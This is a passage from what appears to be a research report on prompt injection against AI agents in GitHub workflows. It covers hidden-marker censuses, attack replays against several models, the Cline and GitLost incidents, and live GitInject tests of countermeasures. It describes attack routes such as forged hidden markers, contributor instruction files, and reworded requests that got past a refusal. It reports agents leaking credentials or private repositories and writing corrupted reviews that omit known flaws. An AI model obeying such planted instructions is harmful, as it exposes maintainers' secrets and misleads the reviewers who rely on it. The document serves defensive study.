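The 1,519 messages from projects to their own agents come from 178 projects, and 71 per cent of the messages help several agents work together. In one project, aidevops, an agent that is free to take a task posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If another agent claimed the task first, it moves on. In other cases, a script reads a marker to decide which agent should handle an issue, or a maintainer hides an instruction for the project's reviewer.

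This use is growing quickly. Between June and September, the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects using such markers in the four-month collection rose from 11 to 69. Nearly half of the markers were in comments, which the census covered thinly, so the true number must be considerably higher.

Project insiders and the projects' own software wrote 97 per cent of the markers, but the markers are plain text that anyone who can comment can copy. A stranger could use the aidevops format to claim every open task, and agents that didn't check which account posted the claims would leave those tasks alone. A forged approval could do more damage, and 47 of the markers recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check.

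Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the programs that read these markers check the author, so nobody knows how many projects a forger could fool. They also didn't see any attack that copied a real marker. The closest case was an issue on Microsoft's Agent Framework in July, where the attacker made up a format for a hidden note claiming that the issue had already passed review.

Removing all hidden text before an agent reads an issue would stop forged markers but also break genuine ones. Nakibly and Babo instead recommend removing hidden text unless it comes from the project's own members or software. This is much less restrictive for a public project than refusing to run the agent for strangers, since the agent still reads the visible part of their reports, but it doesn't protect against instructions in that visible text.

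### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models, but didn't establish whether any of the attacks had worked on its intended agent. Each model received a short description of its job, such as labelling issues, along with the item's title and raw text. It had four simulated tools, including a command line and one for posting comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls each model requested in a single response, but didn't execute them. They then repeated every run with the HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in total.

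| Model | Obeyed the attack | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed seven attacks fully and one in part. It failed against four of the eight attacks that forged a verdict and four of the 19 that targeted secrets. Seven of its eight failures occurred while it was acting as a triage agent, which is worrying because many triage agents run on cheap models.

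The zero success rates are encouraging, but each model responded only once to each of the 43 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent samples of what a project might receive, 43 failures in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate was below about 7 per cent. The simulated agents also lacked the real agents' prompts and software, which could have made attacks easier or harder. The researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step alone.

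Opus returned no answer in about half the runs, which blocked the attack but left the issue unsorted. In six runs it still gave no answer after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible report apparently caused the failure. Haiku often did better, pointing out the injection and still finishing its real task.

With the HTML comments removed, no model obeyed any attack. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose only attacks with instructions in HTML comments, so removing the comments also removed the instructions. The result confirms that a simple filter would have stopped every attack in the census.

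### What the census misses

The census's largest gap is visible text. It doesn't count injections in an issue's title or in the visible part of its description. Nobody has counted attacks in visible text, but they could be common because attackers often don't need to hide their text. The census also leaves out source code, commit messages, instruction files, private repositories, work tickets and error logs.

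Coverage of comments is also poor. In August 2026, when Nakibly and Babo could compare GH Archive with their own collection, the archive held only about 2 per cent of the issues they had collected. They found no attacks in the comments they saw, but those comments were only a sample.

The models that filtered the material may also have missed some attacks. The reviewers could correct false alarms but never saw what the models had rejected. The first filter was Luna, which later followed the instructions in more attacks than any other model in the replay. The researchers had told Luna to treat the hidden text strictly as data, but an attack could in principle still have made it report no attack.

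All these gaps make the count too low. Some of the people counted may have been bounty hunters, which would inflate the count as a measure of how many people meant harm. A project still has to replace a leaked token, whatever the person's intent.

### What the average means for one project

Suppose a project receives 10,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year. At the average rate, the number of hidden attacks it should expect in a year is

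10,000 × 43 / 142,700,000 ≈ 0.003,

or one in about 330 years. A maintainer could reasonably conclude that almost any other security problem deserves attention first.

The average covers all of GitHub, including a vast number of repositories that have no agent to attack. The rate can be much higher at a prominent project such as Google's Gemini CLI, where Nakibly and Babo found four attacks between March and August 2026, more than on any other project. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of the four attacks was number 28,901, so Gemini CLI had received at most that many items by then. Four attacks in 28,901 items is about one in 7,200, more than 400 times the average rate. At this rate, a project that received 10,000 items a year would face 1.4 hidden attacks a year instead of 0.003.

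If that project's triage agent obeyed 19 per cent of attacks, as Luna did in the replay, an attack would succeed roughly once every four years. With one of the other four models, attacks of this quality might never succeed.

These figures are rough because Gemini CLI is the extreme case, four is a small number, and the calculation leaves out attacks in plain view. But they vary enough to show that a maintainer learns little from the GitHub-wide average. It is more useful to know whether the project runs an agent on outsiders' text, whether its workflow file is public, and whether a stranger would gain much by misleading the agent. Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, met all three conditions in early 2026.

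### The Cline compromise

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was an added step that installed the agent OpenClaw. The version was available for about eight hours and reached roughly 4,000 developers' systems, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Cline regards the harm as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and nobody accessed user data, but the intruder could have used the same access to ship something much worse.

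The weakness dated from 21 December 2025, when Cline added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and the agent could run shell commands. Its access token couldn't change the project's code, but the workflow shared a cache (files kept for reuse between runs) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly builds. An outsider who got the triage agent to run code could tamper with the cache. The nightly workflow, which held the credentials for publishing releases, would then use the altered files.

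The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it on 1 January. Khan (2026) recounts in *Clinejection* that he tried four more times to reach the company before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. The next day Khan received an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and he passed it on. Cline replied that it had revoked every old token, but six days later the intruder used the one it had missed.

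The intruder may have got in through an injection, but this is less certain than many retellings suggest. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the triage agent and states that a third party used the token, but it does not establish how that party obtained it. Khan saw signs of cache tampering in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. He wrote that it was unclear whether whoever did this had come in through the triage agent, though this was "the most obvious path".

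The strongest evidence came two days after Cline's announcement, when *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) described a deleted issue recovered from GH Archive. An account that no longer exists had opened the issue on 28 January with an instruction to Cline's triage agent in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue under an innocuous new title. The instruction's wording followed tests that Khan had run on a public copy of the project, so the attacker had evidently found them almost two weeks before Khan published anything. Bargury thinks the account's owner was probably a bounty hunter, because the account had also probed a project that invited security testing.

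An injection was therefore very probably the first step. The attempt is on record, Claude had obeyed a similar title every time Khan tried it on his copy, and the tampering appeared within days. There is still no published log of what the agent did with that issue, and no proof that the person who opened it also published the release, so the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the actor as having "reportedly" exploited the injection.

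The injection alone would have achieved little. The attacker also needed the shared cache and a nightly credential that could publish full releases. The February release was then possible only because Cline failed to revoke the right token. These were ordinary software mistakes, and correcting any one of them in time would have prevented the release even if the model had followed the instructions in the issue title. Cline has since stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials and has replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

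The attack, which had the worst known consequences of any injection, also falls outside the census. Nakibly and Babo's method could not have found it because the instruction was in a visible title.

### Other attacks on live projects

Researchers' demonstrations don't belong in a count of incidents, but a few other cases involve outsiders who went after live repositories uninvited.

Microsoft observed one attack in which the agent followed the planted instructions. In the fork of a documentation project described earlier, the agent found the file named in the planted issue and added code, invisible to readers of the page, that would have stolen site visitors' login sessions. A person or an automated process still had to merge the change for the attack to work, and Microsoft doesn't report that this happened.

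In late February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of well-known projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. On 1 March the campaign prompted an advisory rated high severity, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026). In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) counts seven target repositories and reports that the account ran its own code in at least four.

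Nearly all of that success came from conventional flaws, such as workflows that executed a contributor's code or treated a file name as a command. The worst case was Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Without having to mislead a language model, the attacker stole a credential, made the repository private, deleted years of releases and pushed a suspicious file to an extension marketplace.

The same account also tried prompt injection, and failed. In the Ambient Code project, it proposed a change that replaced the CLAUDE.md file with instructions to alter the README and approve the change. The review workflow loaded the replacement as the project's own guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, warned the maintainers and refused. It did the same when the attacker tried a subtler version. The workflow had also restricted the agent's tools, so a misled model could not have changed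 any files.

*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), published by the monitoring company Datadog, describes two more attempts, both made through issues meant for the company's own triage agent. One contained instructions to relabel every open issue, the other to edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code. The wording showed that the attacker had read the agent's defensive instructions. The agent's output shows that it identified both texts as attacks and carried on sorting the issues. Hamsen and colleagues add that the workflow held no sensitive secrets and couldn't have changed the project's code. Two hours earlier, the same attacker had run code in another Datadog repository through a file name and pushed a harmless commit before other restrictions stopped the attacker from going further.

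In this campaign, all four documented injections failed, while the older techniques worked repeatedly. One campaign against a handful of projects can't establish a general rule, but it suggests one reason injections are rare. An attacker who can exploit an ordinary workflow flaw doesn't need to rely on a model's unpredictable response. If projects fix those flaws, injection may become relatively more attractive.

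The count could also change quickly. On 1 September somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden shell commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises Radware's finding that the commands were meant for workflows that paste such text straight into a shell. Radware found evidence that they ran in two cases and could not tell whether any code had changed. These posts weren't prompt injections, since no model had to read them. But one person made more hostile posts in under an hour than the census found against agents in a year. Someone could aim the same automation at triage agents, and last year's rate would then be a poor guide to future attacks.

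### What data would settle the question

The first thing missing is a count of attacks in visible text. Keyword searches mostly find people discussing injection, so researchers would need models to read the visible text and would then have to check the results by hand, as Nakibly and Babo did for hidden text. The count should include comments, proposed instruction files and deleted items. The Cline issue was already gone when Bargury looked for it, and he recovered it only because GH Archive had kept a copy.

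Comparing the count of hostile texts with how many times agents read text from outsiders, sorted by what the agents were allowed to do, would also be more useful than comparing it with all of GitHub. One attack in 3.3 million items might be one in ten thousand of the items that an agent with a valuable token read, or one in a million, and the published figures don't show which.

The results of attacks are the hardest thing to establish. To know whether an attack worked, an investigator needs the log of the agent's tool calls, and preferably a record of which text was in its context. Datadog kept and published its agent's output, so it could show that the agent had refused. The public record of Cline's case includes no such output. Incident databases can't supply the missing evidence, because they depend on what victims disclose, and victims can't disclose attacks they never notice. Vendors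 could also help. Anthropic, for example, could publish how often its injection probes flag suspicious text in real sessions, and how often the agent had already begun to comply.

GitHub is in the best position to combine this evidence for public projects, since it holds the text, the workflow files and many of the run logs. Suppose it examined a random sample of 10 million runs in which an agent read an outsider's text, and found none in which the agent obeyed an attack. That would show with 95 per cent confidence that agents obey attacks in fewer than one in 3.3 million such runs. A typical project with 10,000 of these runs a year could then expect fewer than one successful attack in 330 years. Projects like Gemini CLI would need a separate sample, because attackers study them individually and a random sample of runs across GitHub would include too few of theirs.

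## Do the limits hold, and what do they cost?

Cline's triage agent had no permission to change the project's code, but its workflow shared a cache with the one that published releases. A limit that looks sound in a workflow's settings can still fail because of something else on the machine or the platform. The most informative tests therefore attack complete workflows running on GitHub. They also measure how much useful work the agent still does, since an agent that stays safe by refusing every outside contribution is of little use to a public project.

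### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run such tests. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow and submits an issue, comment or pull request with planted text. GitHub then starts the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks the results, such as whether a credential appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call.

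The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Four workflows kept the vendors' published settings. For Google's, the researchers chose a trigger that gives a run access to the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. Google documents this option with a security warning. The attacker was always an outsider without write access, and no maintainer approved the run first.

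Not every scenario applies to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations tried, 15 succeeded against at least one model, including at least one serious attack on each vendor's agent. Attacks corrupted a code review in 5 of 6 combinations, stole credentials in 5 of 10, listed the owner's private repositories in 1 of 3, and ran up the owner's bill in all 4. Three of the 15 successes came only from GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so the total somewhat overstates the danger to a project that uses a current model.

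### Instruction files from unmerged contributions

GitInject's main finding is that when a workflow copies a pull request into the agent's folder for review, the harness can load the contributor's instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or Google's equivalent, GEMINI.md) as if the repository owner had written them. An outsider can therefore instruct the agent reviewing their pull request.

To separate the effect of the route from the effect of the request, Isbarov and colleagues put the same two requests in an instruction file and in pull request text, keeping the model and workflow fixed. One request was for a credential, and the other was for a review that overlooked a flaw. Seven of the nine models obeyed both requests in the instruction file, which gives 14 comparisons. The same request failed as pull request text in 10 of them and worked in the other 4.

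| Model | Attacks that worked as pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
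| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The middle column covers more attacks than the paired comparisons, including some made through issues, but leaves out the attack on the owner's bill.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted a real one when hackerbot-claw replaced the Ambient Code project's CLAUDE.md. Models can therefore learn to refuse some requests even when the harness presents them as the owner's. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed the instructions in both test attacks, so a maintainer can't count on the next release to resist them. Training a model to resist these attacks is also harder than training it to resist attacks in issues, because projects write instruction files for agents to obey, and a model that distrusted them all would ignore the project's real conventions.

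Rewording the requests made no difference. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each request and tried them on Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase worked in CLAUDE.md and none worked as pull request text.

The instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, the request for a credential also worked when it was placed in pull request text, though this had failed on the other two platforms. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives both kinds of text the same authority, but they didn't inspect the agent. They wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, so the results don't cover the platforms' own products.

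### Why simulated tests missed most of the successful attacks

Most agent benchmarks intercept each tool call and return a prepared answer instead of running the real tool. AgentDojo, which researchers used to test CaMeL, works this way, as do InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Isbarov and colleagues compared all three with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which had succeeded on GitHub.

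AgentDojo missed 10 of these 14 successes and predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that had failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure for every attack, so they missed all 14 successes. Their predictions still matched the live results 79.7 per cent of the time, against 73.9 per cent for AgentDojo, because most of the attacks failed.

The misses came from things that exist on GitHub's machines but not in a simulator. For example, the standard step that copies a project into the agent's folder can leave the workflow's access token there. A misled agent finds the token on the real machine, but the same request in a simulator returns nothing, so the benchmark records that the attack failed. A simulator could also easily leave out the sandbox gap that Microsoft found in Claude Code.

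Simulators also raised false alarms because they lacked the real sandbox and network rules. In one case, a model suggested attacking a workflow through the error log of a failing test. The attack worked all five times from the repository owner's account, moving a release label to unreviewed code. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because GitHub doesn't supply that trigger with the details of pull requests from forks. A simulator without that rule would have reported a serious flaw that no outsider could exploit.

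These miss rates don't apply to injection tests in general, because six of the ten tasks in the comparison were designed to depend on the real machine. The researchers don't fault the benchmarks for leaving the machine out. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are still good evidence that planted text can't add tool calls to its plan, but they are weaker evidence about a deployed system, where a permitted tool might find a credential that someone left behind.

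### What each countermeasure stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tried countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four steal credentials, four corrupt a review, and one increases running costs. To measure how much the countermeasures impaired ordinary work, they used five review tasks: finding a security flaw, noticing missing tests, not mistaking harmless text for a secret, checking a fix, and spotting outdated documentation.

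| Countermeasure | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the access token in the agent's folder | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
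| Inexpensive combination: token setting, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The same combination, only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The token setting takes one line and doesn't reduce usefulness, so the researchers recommend it for every project, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key for the model provider. Restricting the tools stopped all four thefts but also broke the one ordinary task that needed a command line.

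For projects that accept outside contributions, they recommend the inexpensive combination. Two attacks still work against it. One corrupts a review through pull request text, and the other runs up the owner's bill by persuading the agent to write far more than it needs to. The second worked even on Opus 4.7 because the attacker asks for more of the work the agent is already doing. Each such pull request cost the owner $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the model refused. A hundred would cost at most about $111, which is unwelcome but not severe. Limiting the size of contributions would reduce the cost but also turn away large legitimate changes.

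Author filtering alone stopped all nine attacks. Adding the inexpensive combination only lost another ordinary task in this test, though the extra measures might help if an attacker took over a trusted account. The score of four out of five understates how much filtering disrupts an open project, because it counts kinds of task, and a project might get most of its pull requests from people the filter excludes.

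Removing every Markdown file also hides legitimate changes to the documentation, and it leaves in place the other kinds of file that can configure an agent. Anthropic recommends a narrower approach, in which the workflow loads the agent's instructions from the approved branch. This should block the same instruction-file attacks while leaving the documentation in place, but the researchers didn't test it.

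Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario only five times. On GitHub, all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, but five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 43.4 per cent per run, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6 per cent. The researchers also chose the scenarios in the table, so two out of nine doesn't mean that an attack has a 22 per cent chance of success. Even if the nine scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, nine failures would rule out only success rates above about 28 per cent. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors, who may have changed their products since.

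The ranking of the countermeasures is more reliable than the exact counts because it follows from how each one works. A token can't leak from a machine that doesn't hold it, and an agent that never starts can't follow injected instructions. It is less certain how much the countermeasures reduce the agent's usefulness. There was only one task of each kind, and a project that relies heavily on the kind that failed would lose much more than a fifth of the agent's value.

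### When the harm is a missing warning

Tool restrictions did nothing against the four attacks on reviews. In the version for Claude, the pull request added a subtly flawed security module and an instruction file that put such flaws outside the scope of the review. Claude followed the file and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the module without the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw.

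In the attacked run, the agent read the proposed change and posted a comment, as the project intended. It didn't use a forbidden tool, open a secret file or contact an unfamiliar address. Permission rules and sandboxes control what an agent does, but the harm here came from a finding missing from its review. A check on the agent's output would also find little evidence of the attack, since a corrupted review can look just like a normal review of sound code.

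CaMeL has the same limitation, since planted text can still make a summary false. For a triage agent, designers can limit the harm by restricting its output to one of four labels. That doesn't work for a review agent, because even a choice between "approve" and "reject" includes the answer the attacker wants.

If the agent can't merge changes, flawed code stays out until a person approves it, but that person receives a misleading review. This does little harm if maintainers still read every change as carefully as they did before they had an agent. If they have begun to skim changes that the agent has passed, or if its approval counts towards merging, one bad review could let a flaw into a release.

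Better handling of instruction files would remove the most effective route for attacking reviews. An attacker would then have to use pull request text, which succeeded with GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models but failed with all three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Permission settings can prevent a misled reviewer from publishing a secret, but they cannot make it report what it has seen. The project therefore depends on the model's own resistance to this attack, which gives advocates of training their strongest case.

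### GitLost

GitLost, an attack by the security company Noma, got past GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system built to contain injection. GitHub (2026) had promoted the system as secure by design when it entered public preview in June 2026.

On 6 July, Noma published *GitLost*, by its research lead, Sasi Levi. He describes a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The workflow's agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

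Noma filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. Automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. According to Expert Insights, the agent was Copilot and Noma owned all the repositories. No real organisation lost any data, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, had found no report of a real attack by September.

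Copilot refused the planted request at first. Levi kept trying variations until an added word made the request look like a continuation of the task, and Copilot then complied.

Its permissions allowed the agent to read the private README and publish it in a comment, and it did both. Most of GitHub's safeguards did not trigger because the agent changed no files, contacted no forbidden address and revealed no credentials.

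Levi attributed the danger to the mismatch between what the agent can read and who can write to it, according to SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. Anyone can open a public issue, while the agent had access to the whole organisation. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argued that keeping a repository private protected it only while all its readers were company employees. An agent that reads the repository and also answers strangers removes that protection.

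### A fault in the design or in the configuration

An organisation that used GitHub's system was exposed to the leak that Noma demonstrated only if it had given its agents access to other private repositories. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that these agents can't read other repositories by default. Someone has to create a token with access to them and add it to the workflow. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says that the standard tools can read the current repository and public ones, but that other private repositories need additional authorisation. Levi's statement that an attacker only had to open a public issue at an organisation that used the system, and wait, is therefore too broad.

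GitHub seems to have treated this as a configuration problem. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported soon after the disclosure that the company hadn't responded to a journalist's questions or added the warning that Noma had proposed for its documentation. According to Callahan's *GitLost* (2026), by 30 July GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had issued no security advisory. Callahan writes that GitHub recommends limiting each token to one repository, restricting what agents can post in public, limiting whose text they act on, and having a person review their output.

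Any of the first three would probably have prevented the leak, as would a careful reviewer. Noma's advice was similar. Levi told SC Media that the remedies rely on isolation, staged review and narrow credentials rather than on filtering out the injection. GitLost is therefore a poor argument against containment, since the workflow's owner had assembled the lethal trifecta that Willison described a year earlier.

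The design is still partly to blame. GitHub's compiler can already reject write permissions for the agent. It could also have refused to combine a token for other private repositories with strangers' issues and public replies, or required a person to approve each comment. Most of the information needed for that check is in the workflow file. But an owner could add each power for a sensible reason without any warning about what they allow together. A containment system that depends on every owner noticing this will fail at some organisations.

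Ogenrwot and colleagues' figures suggest that many owners don't set permissions carefully, and the number of people making these decisions is likely to grow. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, including on its free plan (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the standard protections don't cover workflows that grant write permissions directly or add custom jobs, so the safety of those workflows depends on how each owner configures them.

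GitHub's integrity filter could have stopped the attack differently, by hiding items from the agent based on how much the project trusts their source. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents it as a supplement to filters that look for suspicious content, since maintainers can't check everything an agent sees. According to GitHub's *Example*, the "approved" level hides an outsider's issue until a trusted member reacts to it with an approving emoji.

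The filter would have kept Noma's issue from the agent, provided the workflow fetched the issue through it instead of copying the issue into the prompt. But a maintainer has to look at each outside report before the agent can help with it, and may approve a hostile issue that looks like an ordinary request from a colleague, as Noma's did. A project that wants immediate triage gives up less by limiting the agent to one repository. It loses only answers that depend on the organisation's private code, and employees can get those from a separate agent that never reads strangers' text.

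### What would show that containment works in ordinary use

A convincing test would start with workflows that organisations use. Vendors' examples and researchers' test setups can show that a failure is possible, but not how many owners have made the same mistake. Testers could draw a random sample of these workflows and copy each into an isolated organisation on the real platform. They would fill the private repositories with invented data and give the tokens the same permissions as the originals. Owners would have to cooperate, because a public workflow file doesn't show everything a token can access.

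The testers would then assume that the attacker controls everything the model writes, as Kim and colleagues did with Flowsh. The result would show what a fully misled agent could read, change or publish, regardless of whether a particular model happened to refuse a particular text. If none of 300 randomly chosen workflows allowed serious harm, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all such workflows did. They would have to repeat the test when vendors added new tools or kinds of instruction file.

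The same workflows would also have to remain useful. To test this, evaluators should compare the restricted agent with an unrestricted one on the contributions that projects really receive, especially those from outsiders, and measure how long people wait for an answer and how many approvals maintainers have to give. A workflow that is secure because it ignores most newcomers would then score badly, as it should if maintainers installed it to help newcomers.

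Testers need to measure review quality separately, because an agent can stay within every limit and still fail to report a flaw. They could plant known flaws in many pull requests and have the agent review each one twice, with and without hostile text. If it found 80 flaws in 100 pull requests without the hostile text but only 40 with it, the project would lose half of the warnings it relies on.
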